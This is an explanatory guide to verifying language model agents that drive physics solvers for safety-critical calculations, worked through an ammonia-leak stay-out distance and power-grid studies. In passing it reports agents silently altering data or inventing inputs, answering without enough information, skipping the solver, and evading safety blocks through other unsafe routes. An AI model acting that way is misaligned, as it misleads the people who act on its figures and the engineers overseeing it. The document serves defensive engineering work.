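# How to verify language model agents that run physics solvers for safety-critical field calculations

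## How a language model agent produces a field calculation

A language model agent for field calculations is software that takes a request in ordinary words, reads current measurements, runs a numerical model of a physical process and reports a number that people act on, such as the distance a crew must keep from a gas leak or the power a transmission line is carrying. Most published examples come from research groups. *A Locally Deployable Tool-Grounded LLM Multi-agent Framework for Automating Methane Emission Analysis* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that coordinate field sensors and weather data while a conventional plume program does the computing. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) reviews a growing number of similar systems for electricity grids and tests four of its own.

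Engineers were checking computed safety figures long before language models existed, and most of their methods still apply. In older practice, a trained person chose the inputs, ran the physics program and read off the result. An agent now does all three steps, and its report reads just as fluently when it has made a mistake in one of them. Checking only the physics program leaves these steps unchecked.

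### Agents, harnesses and solvers

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. By itself, it can only output text. Here, an agent is a language model that chooses and makes calls to software tools to complete a task. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) treats the agent as another software component. It receives text, a prompt template sets its role, the model generates output text, and further code turns that output into something other programs can execute.

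The harness is the ordinary software around the model. The AI company Anthropic defines it as the system that "processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls, and returns results". A tool call is a structured request from the agent to run a program with stated arguments, for instance a plume program with a leak rate of 50 and a wind speed of 4. The response is called the tool return. Because the harness is conventional code, engineers can test it like any other code, and it is the natural place for checks that must run every time.

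A solver is a program that computes a physical quantity from a mathematical model and given inputs. Rojas and colleagues use "trusted tool" to mean a tool that can still be wrong, but whose assumptions are explicit and whose output an engineer can check for convergence and physical sense.

### The worked example: an ammonia leak

Suppose a maintenance crew finds ammonia leaking at ground level from a fitting on an open site and asks a language model agent how far back to stay. They want the stay-out distance, the downwind distance within which the gas concentration exceeds a set limit.

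The usual first estimate comes from the Gaussian plume model. Wind carries the gas away while turbulence spreads it sideways and upward, and the model assumes that the time-averaged concentration follows a bell curve in both of those directions. For a steady leak at ground level, the highest concentration at any given distance lies on the centreline of the plume, at the ground:

C = Q / (π u σy σz)

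C is the concentration in grams per cubic metre, Q is the leak rate in grams per second and u is the wind speed in metres per second. The symbols σy and σz are the standard deviations of the crosswind and vertical bell curves, in metres. The denominator contains π instead of the 2π used for free air because the ground reflects gas that would otherwise spread downward, which doubles the concentration.

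Distance enters through σy and σz, since both grow as the plume travels. How fast they grow depends on how turbulent the air is, and meteorologists sort that into stability classes from A (very unstable, with strong mixing) to F (very stable). Class D, neutral, fits an overcast sky. For class D in open country the standard coefficients, with x the downwind distance in metres, are:

σy = 0.08 x / √(1 + 0.0001 x)

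σz = 0.06 x / √(1 + 0.0015 x)

The coefficients come from the meteorologist Gary Briggs, whose *Diffusion Estimation for Small Emissions* lists them as plume half-widths, which are √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the standard deviation. Dividing his 0.10 and 0.07 by 1.25 gives 0.08 and 0.056, so the two sets of coefficients agree up to rounding.

The limit is 160 parts per million (ppm), which the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Ammonia Results* gives as the 60-minute value of AEGL-2, the second of three acute exposure guideline levels. The US National Research Council's *Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Selected Airborne Chemicals* (2008) defines AEGL-2 as the concentration above which people, including susceptible ones, could suffer lasting harm or lose some of their ability to escape. The council's committee started from volunteers who breathed 110 ppm for two hours, the most sensitive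 of whom found the irritation offensive, and scaled to other durations by keeping the product of squared concentration and time constant. For one hour that gives √(110² × 2), or about 156 ppm, which rounds to the tabulated 160.

A mole of gas at 25 °C fills about 24.5 litres and a mole of ammonia weighs 17.03 grams, so the 160 ppm limit is about 111 mg/m³. With Q = 50 g/s and u = 4 m/s, the concentration falls to the limit when σy σz reaches 50 / (π × 4 × 0.1114), or 35.7 m². At 89 m, σy is 7.09 m and σz is 5.02 m, which gives a product of 35.6 m². The stay-out distance is therefore about 89 m.

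The distance of 89 m is uncertain. It becomes 93 m if the coefficient in σz is 0.056 instead of 0.06. Briggs matched his curves to the published ones between 100 m and 10 km, so 89 m is also just outside the domain of validity, the range of conditions in which a solver has been shown to be accurate enough. The extrapolation is short, but a solver's output is incomplete without a note of it. The averaging times are compatible, because Briggs's method is meant for averages over 30 to 60 minutes and the limit is a 60-minute average.

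Verification is one of three kinds of checks engineers make on such a figure. It checks whether the program solved its equations correctly and whether the system meets its specification. Here, an engineer can put 89 m back into the formula and see whether the result is about 111 mg/m³.

Validation means checking against measurements that the model represents reality well enough for its intended use. A program can solve the plume equation perfectly and still be wrong about the site. The National Research Council describes how Pedersen and Selig ran a dispersion model on two ammonia accidents, a tanker crash in Houston that released 17.2 tonnes and a tank failure in Potchefstroom, South Africa, that released 38 tonnes. Their model overestimated the distance at which deaths ceased by 2.9 times in the first accident and 2.5 times in the second. Both errors were on the cautious side, but a model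 could also underestimate that distance in another accident.

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far the true value may be from the computed one, and why. Briggs gave a rough estimate for his own method, warning that real ground concentrations may often differ from the calculated ones by a factor of two.

### From the request to the report

Designers divide the agent's work in different ways. *PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits a grid study into parsing the intent, retrieving background knowledge, executing the tool and writing a structured report. Five steps are enough to describe the work of an agent that also reads live sensors, and each can fail in its own way.

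1. Interpret the request. The model turns the crew's question into a task with a substance, a quantity and a limit. The crew named no limit and no exposure time, so the agent has to supply both. If it takes the 10-minute AEGL-2 value of 220 ppm, the distance shrinks to 76 m. If it takes the one-hour AEGL-3 value of 1,100 ppm, the threshold for life-threatening effects, the distance is 33 m. Either would be a correct answer to a question nobody asked.

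2. Collect the sensor values. A reading reaches the model only as text or as a number in a tool return. In Xia's architecture a digital twin, a software representation that stays synchronised with the physical plant, supplies it. The reading may be old, come from the wrong instrument or carry the wrong unit. Say the wind feed froze at 4 m/s and the wind has since dropped to 2 m/s under the same overcast sky. The formula now gives 128 m, and the agent still arrives at 89 m.

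3. Set up the solver. The model selects a program and fills in its arguments, and a wrong argument can be perfectly well formed. She and colleagues note, citing earlier tests, that general-purpose models writing load-flow code invent technical details and silently alter the network data. They also count confusion between a built-in test case and the user's own uploaded file among the most common causes of failure. The plume program has a similar trap, because a second set of coefficients exists for cities, where buildings stir the air. With that set the open site gets a stay-out distance of 40 m.

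4. Run the solver. The harness executes the call and the solver computes. A crash at this point is easy to notice. A silent error, a wrong value that arrives in the correct format with no error message, is much harder. Imagine a plume program that starts its search at 100 m because the coefficients start there. It finds 128 ppm, already below the limit, and returns a stay-out distance of zero.

5. Report the result. The model writes the answer in words, and can still change the value or the unit as it does so: 89 feet is 27 m.

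Each of these mistakes would leave the crew standing in gas above the limit. This is partly due to the choice of examples, since errors can also lengthen the distance. Of the wrong answers, only the zero would look odd to a reader.

### Why the model does not do the physics itself

A capable model could write down a distance without running the solver. Rojas and colleagues argue against allowing this, partly because of how models are trained. Models learn to predict the next token in a large body of text, and that objective does not enforce conservation of energy or the laws of electric circuits. Readers also cannot tell from the finished text whether a solver computed a number or the model generated it from learned patterns.

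For example, in their tutorial they gave GPT-4o a textbook problem about three electrical loads in parallel. It returned the correct active power, apparent power and power factor, but gave the reactive power as 100 var when its other figures implied about 155. A reader would have to redo the calculation to notice the error.

Their rule is that a system may report a numerical result only if a trusted tool produced it and it has passed an explicit check. They tested the trusted-tool requirement on power flow, the standard calculation of the voltage at each junction (or bus) of a grid and the power on each line. The equations are nonlinear, so a solver corrects its estimate repeatedly until the power entering and leaving every bus balances. Their agent, PFAgent (a different program from She and colleagues' system of the same name), passes the equations to an established solver, PandaPower.

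Rojas and colleagues ran three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) in two conditions. In the first, the model worked alone, with the grid data in its prompt, and had to write out the full solution. In the second, the same model ran as PFAgent and could call the solver. They tested both conditions on four standard grids with 14 to 118 buses. They made 40 variants of each grid by randomly shifting loads and generator settings, because the original grids probably appear in the training data. The ranges below run from the best of the three models to the worst.

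| Test grid | Mean line-flow error, model alone (MW) | Mean power imbalance per bus, model alone (MW) | Mean line-flow error, model with solver (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 2.29–5.23 | 1.24–8.58 | 0.0025 |
| 30 buses | 6.43–10.93 | 8.64–12.21 | 0.0024 |
| 57 buses | 31.10–40.64 | 33.68–44.38 | 0.0025 |
| 118 buses | 53.66–98.79 | 60.66–95.19 | 0.0016–0.0025 |

Working alone, the models got steadily worse on line flows as the grids grew, and on the largest grid their answers left tens of megawatts unaccounted for at an average bus. Voltage errors did not rise steadily with grid size. The mean error was 0.087 to 0.100 of the nominal voltage on the 57-bus grid, roughly the full width of the usual permitted band (0.95 to 1.05), but under 0.01 on the 118-bus grid. GPT-5.5, the newer version, did worse than GPT-5.4 on line flows in the two largest grids.

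The errors in the last column are measured against reference answers that also came from PandaPower, so close agreement was almost guaranteed, as Rojas and colleagues acknowledge. An error of 0.0025 MW is about what rounding to two decimal places produces. The result shows that the agents called the solver and passed its numbers on intact, but not that those numbers describe a real grid. The researchers also give a power imbalance below one millionth of a megawatt for the agent, but they computed it from the solver's output before rounding, so it applies to the solver rather than to the agent's report.

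Later models will probably narrow the gap. A better reason to use a solver is that engineers can examine its equations and limits once, then rely on it to give the same output for the same inputs. They have nothing comparable to examine when a model produces a distance by text prediction.

Language models can also make mistakes that have nothing to do with arithmetic. *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) tested ten models on 200 power-system questions, written by hand to provoke hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in the facts or in the supplied data. There were 40 questions in each of five categories. The models had no tools, no code execution and no hint that they could decline to answer. Two of the researchers graded the 2,000 answers without knowing which model had written them, and agreed on 97.85 per cent before discussion.

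| Category | What counts as a failure | Correct, ten models | Correct, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | A computed value outside the tolerance, or a decision that is not the best one | 31.00% | 60% |
| Network topology | A wrong, missing or invented connection | 30.00% | 70% |
| Constraint verification | A missed or falsely reported breach of an operating limit | 21.75% | 62.5% |
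| False premise | Accepting an invalid assumption or rejecting a valid one | 55.25% | 87.5% |
| Abstention | Answering without enough information, or declining when there is enough | 58.75% | 87.5% |

The ten models averaged 39.35 per cent overall, but several of them were small, one with only 3 billion parameters. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 73.5 per cent on questions intended to be difficult. Each cell covers only 40 questions, so percentages near 50 per cent are uncertain by about 15 points either way.

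For anyone building an agent, the differences between the categories matter more than the averages. A solver can do the numerical work and most of the checking against limits, and a verified data file can supply the topology. But false premises and missing information come in with the request, before any solver runs. On the abstention questions, the ten models were right 41.43 per cent of the time when there was no valid answer and 77.89 per cent of the time when there was one. The ammonia crew might easily forget to give a leak rate, and the agent should then ask for it. If the agent makes up a rate instead, a plume program will accept it and return a distance.

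When Chowdhury and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 verified network data, its score on the 40 topology questions rose from 28 to 39. In a separate experiment, the model had to find the best places for one to three small generators on a feeder line in 40 scenarios. Alone, it found the best placement in 20 per cent of them. When a solver evaluated up to ten of its proposals per scenario, it succeeded in 42.5 per cent with a single round of proposals and 70 per cent when it could revise them over five rounds. A simple rule of thumb with the same solver reached 55 per cent, so only part of the improvement came from the language model. In 12 of the 40 scenarios, the model still chose the wrong placement after five rounds, even though it had solver results for every option it had proposed.

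## Deciding how much checking the calculation needs

Every check takes time, and a crew near a leak has little. Engineers therefore need to decide before testing how accurate the answer has to be and how often it may be wrong. Otherwise, they can't judge whether a test result is good enough. An agent that gives a wrong distance in 3 runs out of 100 may be acceptable for planning where to put a fence but far too unreliable for responding to an ammonia leak.

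### Writing the requirement

The US space agency's rules for simulations are a useful starting point. Under NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), a project team must record what its model is for, which decisions the results will inform and the criteria for accepting it. A field calculation needs a few more entries, because people act on it within minutes. The requirement for the ammonia agent could look like this, with illustrative numbers that a real site would have to set for itself:

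| Entry | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The downwind distance, in metres, within which the one-hour average concentration at ground level exceeds 160 ppm |
| Decision | Where the supervisor places the barrier |
| Who acts, and how fast | The crew, on foot, within five minutes of asking |
| Dangerous error | A distance that is too short |
| Largest tolerable error | 5% too short or 50% too long, compared with what the solver returns for the correct inputs |
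| Tolerable failure rate | Too short in at most 1 request in 1,000, too long in at most 1 in 20 |
| If the agent cannot answer | It passes the request to the duty engineer within two minutes, in at most 1 request in 10 |

The 5 per cent limit is tight because the concentration near 89 m falls almost as the inverse square of the distance, so a barrier at 84.5 m would stand in about 178 ppm instead of 160. Every wrong distance in the worked example breaks the limit, including the 89 m from the frozen wind feed. The agent should always round up, since rounding to the nearest ten metres would turn a correct 84 m into 80 m and use up almost the whole tolerance.

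Too long a distance is also a problem, though a smaller one. The crew might be unable to reach the valve that stops the leak, or might start to ignore the agent.

This tolerance covers only the agent's mistakes, not errors in the plume model. If the real concentrations are twice the calculated ones, which Briggs thought could often happen, the limit lies at 128 m, and the crew would be too close even if the agent ran the solver perfectly. The site needs a separate safety margin for model error.

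The acceptable failure rate should depend on how often people will use the agent. At a site with ten requests a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means one dangerously short distance per century on average. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 test runs without a failure, and a stricter rate would take more.

Without the last entry in the table, an agent that declined every request would meet all the others. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. In one of them, researchers blocked 94 per cent of the unsafe actions of agents that carried out transactions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and its tasks have little in common with plume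 calculations, but its measure is still worth using, which is the share of all requests that the agent completes correctly and without breaking a safety rule.

People should write the requirement themselves, including any version that software will check automatically. A mistranslated requirement is an especially bad error because every later test would then check the calculation against the wrong requirement. On one benchmark in the same review, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept their meaning. Dantas and colleagues give most of their main findings the lowest certainty rating, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

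### Consequence and influence

NASA grades how much rigour a model needs by how much harm a wrong decision could do and how much the decision relies on the model. The matrix below comes from an appendix to the standard. Its bracketed consequences are for people; NASA has separate scales for equipment, cost and schedule.

| Influence of the model | Negligible | Minor (first aid) | Moderate (minor injury) | Significant (severe injury) | Catastrophic (permanent disability or death) |
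|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling: there is no other information | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Significant: another credible model or data from a similar system support it | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate: the model and other evidence carry similar weight | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| Minor: the decision rests mainly on other evidence | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
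| Negligible: the model adds very little | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

A model in a red cell is a clear candidate for the full standard, which has 43 requirements. For a model in a yellow cell, the project's managers and NASA's technical authority decide how much of the standard to apply. For one in a green cell, there is no pressing reason to apply it.

The ammonia calculation belongs in the last column, because AEGL-2 marks the onset of lasting harm and people much closer to the leak could die. If the crew has only the agent's answer, the influence is controlling and the cell is red. Adding a second plume program would not change the colour. If the supervisor instead moves the barrier according to readings from a portable ammonia meter, and uses the calculated distance only as a starting point, the influence drops to minor and the cell turns yellow. A meter may well cost less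 than gathering the evidence required for a red cell, but a momentary reading is not a one-hour average and someone has to walk towards the gas to take it.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) applies the same principle to medical devices. Its standard *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), still the current edition and now listed as VVUQ 40, bases the credibility a model needs on how much people rely on it as evidence and on what happens if the decision is wrong. ASME (2026) has also published a worked example in which engineers simulate a fatigue test to find the worst-case size of a part for an artificial knee.

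Sometimes a team cannot gather the evidence that the grading requires. For such cases, slides on the ASME standard by NIBIB, the US biomedical imaging and bioengineering institute, suggest redefining what the model is used for, which changes the risk and therefore the evidence needed. The ammonia site could do this by letting the agent propose a first barrier position only where a meter is available.

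In its 2024 revision, NASA also split the assessment of credibility into two parts. A capability assessment covers the model as developed, including its underlying data, verification and validation. A results assessment covers one use of the model, including where the inputs came from, how uncertain the answer is and how sensitive it is to changes in the inputs. NASA illustrates both with a scale from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4, and advises against combining the scores, so a high score for the solver's validation cannot offset a low score for an input of unknown origin.

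This division of labour is helpful for an agent. Engineers can assess the plume program at their desks, once per software release. The agent's own work falls almost entirely under the results assessment, which has to be repeated for every request. With a five-minute limit, the harness will have to do most of that assessment automatically.

### Whether a later step would catch the error

Engineers who build safety-related software face a similar problem with their tools. A compiler that mistranslates a correct program can cause an accident, so engineers gather evidence that the compiler is reliable enough for the job, a process called tool qualification. How much evidence they need depends partly on whether anyone would notice the tool's error.

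The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets out one such scheme in IEC 61508-3, its general standard for safety-related software. EL-Sayed (2024) explains in *IEC 61508* that the 2010 edition classifies tools by how they can affect the finished program. T1 tools, such as text editors, contribute nothing to the executable code. T2 tools help with testing and can miss a defect but not create one, while T3 tools, such as compilers, can introduce errors. EL-Sayed criticises the scheme because it does not scale the qualification of T2 and T3 tools with the level of safety required, and because it exempts T1 tools from risk analysis even where their errors would affect safety.

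The draft third edition takes into account whether a tool's errors would be detected. In the version EL-Sayed presented, a tool that can introduce errors into a function with the highest safety impact needs the top confidence level, 4, if nobody would detect them. Level 3 is enough if a check on data derived from the tool's output would reveal the errors, and level 1 if a check on its direct input or output would. The levels may differ in the final edition. According to a catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, but the entry still listed it as in development.

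Aviation has a comparable system in DO-178C, its standard for airborne software, and the companion document DO-330 on tools. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts DO-178C as a means of compliance in *AC 20-115D*. According to the guidance document *FTP 1055*, a tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. The tool vendor Rapita Systems summarises the levels required for the most critical software. A tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's program must meet level 1, the strictest of five. A tool that can miss errors but not introduce them needs level 5, or level 4 if engineers also rely on it to drop or reduce some other process.

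The same reasoning applies to an agent's tool calls, but it depends on what the check compares. Suppose the agent uses the city coefficients for the open site and reports 40 m. An engineer who puts 40 m back into the formula with the same coefficients gets the right concentration, so the check passes. To catch the mistake, the harness has to compare the coefficients in the tool call with a site record that the agent did not write. Designers should list the errors they are worried about and name the check that would catch each one. Any error without a check has to be rare enough on its own to meet the requirement.

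### What carries over to a language model

Grading by consequence, influence and detection works as well for an agent as for any other software, because none of the three depends on how the software works inside. Much of the evidence these frameworks call for is harder to carry over to agents.

Tool qualification mostly relies on the assumption that a program which passed a test will keep behaving the same way. A language model usually picks its tokens with some randomness, so its tool calls can differ even when the request is the same, and a small change of wording can also alter them. At the top confidence level in the IEC draft, the highly recommended evidence includes an architecture specification and tests of each module. A compiler's developers can supply both, but a language model has no separate module for reading units or picking a stability class that anyone could specify and test.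 IEC also requires engineers to qualify each new version of a support tool, which is difficult if the company hosting the model updates it without notice. The scheme covers off-line tools, which engineers use while developing a system. An agent that answers during a leak is part of the running system, so tool qualification is only an analogy for it.

In the February 2026 handbook to its standard, NASA (2026) distinguishes AI that is itself the model, AI that produces the model's inputs and AI that automates a step in the work. The standard's methods should suit most cases in which AI predicts how the real system will behave. They may be less applicable to generative chatbots that only support the work, for which NASA recommends evaluation criteria from the AI field. An agent that sets up a plume program is hard to classify because it doesn't make the prediction itself but can change the answer.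 However, NASA wants teams to assess how any AI in the process affects the credibility of the result, and that clearly includes such an agent.

Human analysts don't always produce the same result twice either, and engineers have long managed this by training them and reviewing their work. Review also works well for agents, and an agent can be tested on 3,000 trial leaks, which no human analyst could be. But a flaw in a widely used model affects every site that runs it at the same time, while one analyst's bad habit affects only one office.

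The practical approach is to qualify the solver and the harness checks, whose results are repeatable, and to treat the model's output as unverified until it passes those checks.

### How much the agent may do

The amount of checking also depends on what the designers allow the agent to do. Each permission in this table includes the ones above it:

| Permission | What can newly go wrong | Checking that it adds |
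|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | The agent picks the wrong substance, limit or exposure time, or guesses a missing detail | The crew confirms a restated request; engineers test reworded and incomplete requests |
| Choose the inputs | The agent uses an old reading, a wrong unit or unsuitable coefficients | The harness traces every value to its source and compares it with permitted ranges and the domain of validity |
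| Write or alter solver code | The agent runs a program that nobody has verified or validated | Engineers verify the changed program, and validate it again if the physics changed, before anyone acts on the result |

An agent that only interprets requests chooses from a list of prepared calculations. The harness reads the wind sensor, looks up the site's coefficients and fills in the tool call. Most of the system is then ordinary software that engineers can test with standard methods. However, the system is less flexible. If the leak is in a courtyard between tall buildings and the prepared calculations all assume open ground, the agent has to pass the request on.

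An agent that also chooses inputs could select the city coefficients for that courtyard, perhaps correctly. But each added choice multiplies the number of possible tool calls. With 3 exposure limits, 6 stability classes and 2 coefficient sets, there are 36 combinations before anyone enters a leak rate or wind speed. Most are wrong for any given leak, but range checks can't detect them because they look normal. The harness needs an independent source to check each choice against, and where it has one, it could often use that source to set the input without the agent.

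Letting an agent write code is a different kind of permission, because the evidence about the solver no longer applies once the program has changed. NASA expects teams to evaluate, justify and authorise any change to a released model before they implement it, which nobody can do properly in five minutes. An agent can still draft a better solver in the office, where engineers then test and release it like any other.

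For the ammonia crew, the agent only needs to interpret requests. The weather station supplies the wind and the data for the stability class, a site file supplies the coefficients, and the crew or a table of fitting sizes supplies the leak rate. Designers who want to let the agent do more should be able to name the requests that the simpler agent would have to refuse.

### What governments had asked for by late 2026

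On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that run physical processes in places such as power stations and water works. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the four principles are to understand the risks of AI, consider where to use it, establish governance for it, and build safety and security into the systems that contain it. The risks listed in the guidance include process models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes. An agent that reports a distance without running the solver would be an example of such a bypass. The principles are advice to operators and set no error limits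 or failure rates.

The European Union's AI Act goes further and places legal duties on the providers and users of high-risk systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that calculates line loadings for a grid operator could be covered if it counts as a safety component, while one that advises a maintenance crew at a chemical site is less clearly covered. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

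## Verifying and validating the solver itself

Engineers should verify and validate the solver before anyone relies on it in the field. ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), now usually called VVUQ 20, divides this work into three steps, done in order. Code verification checks the program for mistakes, solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular result, and validation compares results with measurements. Skipping verification is risky because a program with a coding mistake can still match a measurement by luck. Even a sound solver will give a wrong distance if the agent sends it a wrong wind speed, so the agent's inputs need separate checks.

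### Code verification

The simplest test is a problem whose exact answer the engineers already know. For the ammonia leak, they can calculate several stay-out distances by hand from the plume formula and compare them with the program's. They can also check that related inputs give consistent answers. Doubling both the leak rate and the wind speed leaves the distance unchanged, so 100 g/s at 4 m/s must give the same 128 m as 50 g/s at 2 m/s. The faulty program that starts its search at 100 m would pass this test but fail the one where the correct distance is 89 m, so the tests need to include short distances as well as long ones.

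Most real sites have no exact formula for the airflow, so a computational fluid dynamics (CFD) program divides the air into a grid of small cells and solves the flow equations approximately in each one. Engineers test such a program with the method of manufactured solutions, in which they choose the answer first and then work out the problem it solves.

Suppose gas spreads through a strip of still air between two walls that absorb it. The concentration c then obeys −K c″ = s, where K is the diffusion coefficient, c″ is the second derivative of c across the strip and s is the rate at which gas enters at each point. With a strip one unit wide, an engineer could proceed like this:

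1. Choose a solution, for instance c = sin(πx), which is zero at both walls.
2. Put it into the equation, which gives s = Kπ² sin(πx).
3. Give the program this s and see whether it returns sin(πx).

The chosen solution doesn't have to be realistic, because this test is only about the mathematics.

Even a correct program will not return sin(πx) exactly, because its grid is finite. Its error should be roughly proportional to hᵖ, where h is the grid spacing and p is the order of accuracy. The standard scheme for this equation has order 2, so halving the spacing should cut the error to a quarter. The table shows the error at the middle of the strip for a correct program and for one in which a typo makes K too large by 2 per cent.

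| Grid spacing | Correct program | Program with the wrong K |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5.3% too high | 3.2% too high |
| 1/8 | 1.3% too high | 0.7% too low |
| 1/16 | 0.3% too high | 1.6% too low |

The correct program's error falls by a factor of about four each time, so the observed order matches the theoretical one. The faulty program is more accurate on the first two grids, so an engineer who ran only one coarse grid would have preferred it, but its error settles near 2 per cent instead of approaching zero.

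The Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis (2008), where several groups applied a simplified version of the ASME procedure to the same flow, required the groups to test their programs against manufactured solutions before any validation. They had to test only the program options that the validation problem used. For the ammonia site, this means that a test with the open-country coefficients provides no evidence about the city coefficients, and each stability class needs its own test.

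### Solution verification

On a real site nobody knows the exact answer, so engineers estimate the numerical error from how much the result changes as they refine the grid. Suppose a CFD program calculates the ammonia concentration at one point near the leak as 116 ppm on a coarse grid, 104 ppm with half the spacing and 101 ppm with half the spacing again. *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial from the NPARC Alliance, which develops the flow solver WIND, explains how to estimate the error from three such results.

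The first calculation gives the observed order of accuracy:

p = ln[(116 − 104) / (104 − 101)] / ln 2 = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2

Richardson extrapolation then uses this order to estimate the result on an infinitely fine grid:

101 + (101 − 104) / (2² − 1) = 100 ppm

Finally, the grid convergence index (GCI), which the engineer Patrick Roache proposed, turns the remaining difference into an error band for the finest grid:

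GCI = 1.25 × (|101 − 104| / 101) / (2² − 1) = 1.2%

The 1.25 is a safety factor for studies with three or more grids. With only two grids, an engineer must assume the order rather than observe it, so the recommended factor is 3 and the index rises to 3.0 per cent. The NPARC Alliance also advises refining the spacing by a factor of at least 1.1, since smaller changes are hard to tell apart from rounding and other errors.

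The index depends on the grids being fine enough for the error to shrink at a steady rate. The tutorial's check is to divide the index for the two coarser grids by 2ᵖ times the index for the two finer ones, which should give about 1. Its example, the pressure recovery in a supersonic inlet, gives 1.002. But if the engineer calculated p from the same three grids, the ratio simplifies to the finest result divided by the middle one, here 101/104 or 0.97. It will then be close to 1 whenever those two results are close, whether or not the error is shrinking steadily.

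Comparing the observed order with the theoretical one is more informative. In the inlet example, the observed order was 1.79 instead of 2, a difference the NPARC Alliance attributes to causes such as uneven grids and shock waves. A fourth grid is better still, if there is time to run it. Results that go up and down, such as 104, 101 and 103, have no observed order, and automatic checks should treat them as a failure. Refinement also has a limit, because accumulated rounding errors can become the largest source of numerical error on extremely fine grids, according to *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*.

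A small index means that a program's result is close to the value the program converges to, but that value may be wrong. For example, the three results from the program with the mistyped K have an observed order of 2.0 and an index of 0.4 per cent, although the finest result is 1.6 per cent off. Only code verification would reveal the mistake.

The plume program has no grid, but the step size in its search for the stay-out distance also limits its accuracy. If it tries distances in steps of 10 m, its answer can be up to 10 m off, which is more than the site's requirement allows. The engineers should reduce the step until the answer stops changing.

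### Validation against a measurement

Now suppose a sensor in a field test measured 92 ppm at the point where the program calculated 101 ppm. VVUQ 20 starts with the comparison error, the simulated value S minus the measured value D:

E = S − D = 101 − 92 = 9 ppm

Part of this difference may have nothing to do with the model. The grid contributes an uncertainty of 1.2 ppm, the program's inputs 6 ppm (because nobody knew the wind and leak rate exactly) and the measurement 5 ppm. If these are independent, they combine into the validation uncertainty:

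u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²) = √(1.2² + 6² + 5²) = 7.9 ppm

The model's own error then probably lies within E ± u_val, between 1.1 and 16.9 ppm. The program seems to overestimate the concentration at this point, though possibly by very little. An overestimate errs on the safe side for the ammonia crew because it would lengthen the stay-out distance.

The three uncertainties must have the same confidence level. The Workshop on CFD Uncertainty Analysis treats the GCI as a 95 per cent estimate, so the other two must also be 95 per cent estimates. If the 5 ppm came from a data sheet that gives one standard deviation, the 95 per cent figure would be about 10 ppm. That would raise u_val to 11.7 ppm, and the model error could then be positive or negative.

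*On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* (Eça, Dowding and Roache, 2020) explains that the procedure only estimates the model's error, for one quantity under one set of conditions. The result is therefore not a pass or a fail, and whether an error of up to 17 ppm is acceptable depends on the requirement. A poor experiment can also make a model look good. If the sensor's uncertainty were 20 ppm, u_val would be 20.9 ppm and the difference of 9 ppm would be well within it, but only because the measurement was too imprecise to reveal much about the model's error.

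### Acceptance limits for gas dispersion models

Turbulence makes every outdoor release different, even under the same average wind, so a comparison with one release is weak evidence of a model's accuracy. Modellers therefore compare predictions with measurements from many releases. *Air quality model performance evaluation* (Chang and Hanna, 2004) reviews the statistics for this and recommends using several, because none is best for every purpose.

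Three of these statistics are common. The last column gives their values for four invented releases with measured concentrations of 200, 100, 40 and 20 ppm and predicted ones of 150, 120, 15 and 25 ppm.

| Measure | Definition | Perfect value | Acceptance limit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction within a factor of two (FAC2) | Share of predictions between half and twice the measured value | 1 | Above 0.5 | 0.75 |
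| Fractional bias (FB) | (Mean measured − mean predicted) / average of the two means | 0 | −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Normalised mean square error (NMSE) | Mean squared difference / (mean measured × mean predicted) | 0 | Below 4 | 0.13 |

The example passes all three, even though the third prediction is less than half the measured value. High concentrations dominate FB and NMSE, so a large relative error at a low concentration hardly affects them. The barrier at the ammonia site stands where the concentration is only 160 ppm, so this could matter if the calibration releases produced thousands of ppm near the source.

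The limits are also too loose to serve as a safety margin. A model can pass with a fractional bias of 0.3, which means that the measured concentrations are on average 35 per cent higher than its predictions. If that were true of the plume program, the correct distance for the ammonia leak would be about 104 m instead of 89 m. A model can also meet the limit for FAC2 even if it is wrong by more than a factor of two in almost half of all cases.

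According to *Use of Urban 2000 Field Data*, by Hanna, Fabian and colleagues, Chang and Hanna based the limits on long experience with many models and field data sets, mostly from research-grade experiments with good measurements of the wind and the release. The comparisons used the highest concentration on each arc, a curved line of sensors at a fixed distance from the source, so a model can score well even if it sends the plume in the wrong direction. Hanna and colleagues say the limits are not firm and expect models to do worse with poorer inputs, which a crew near a leak is likely to have.

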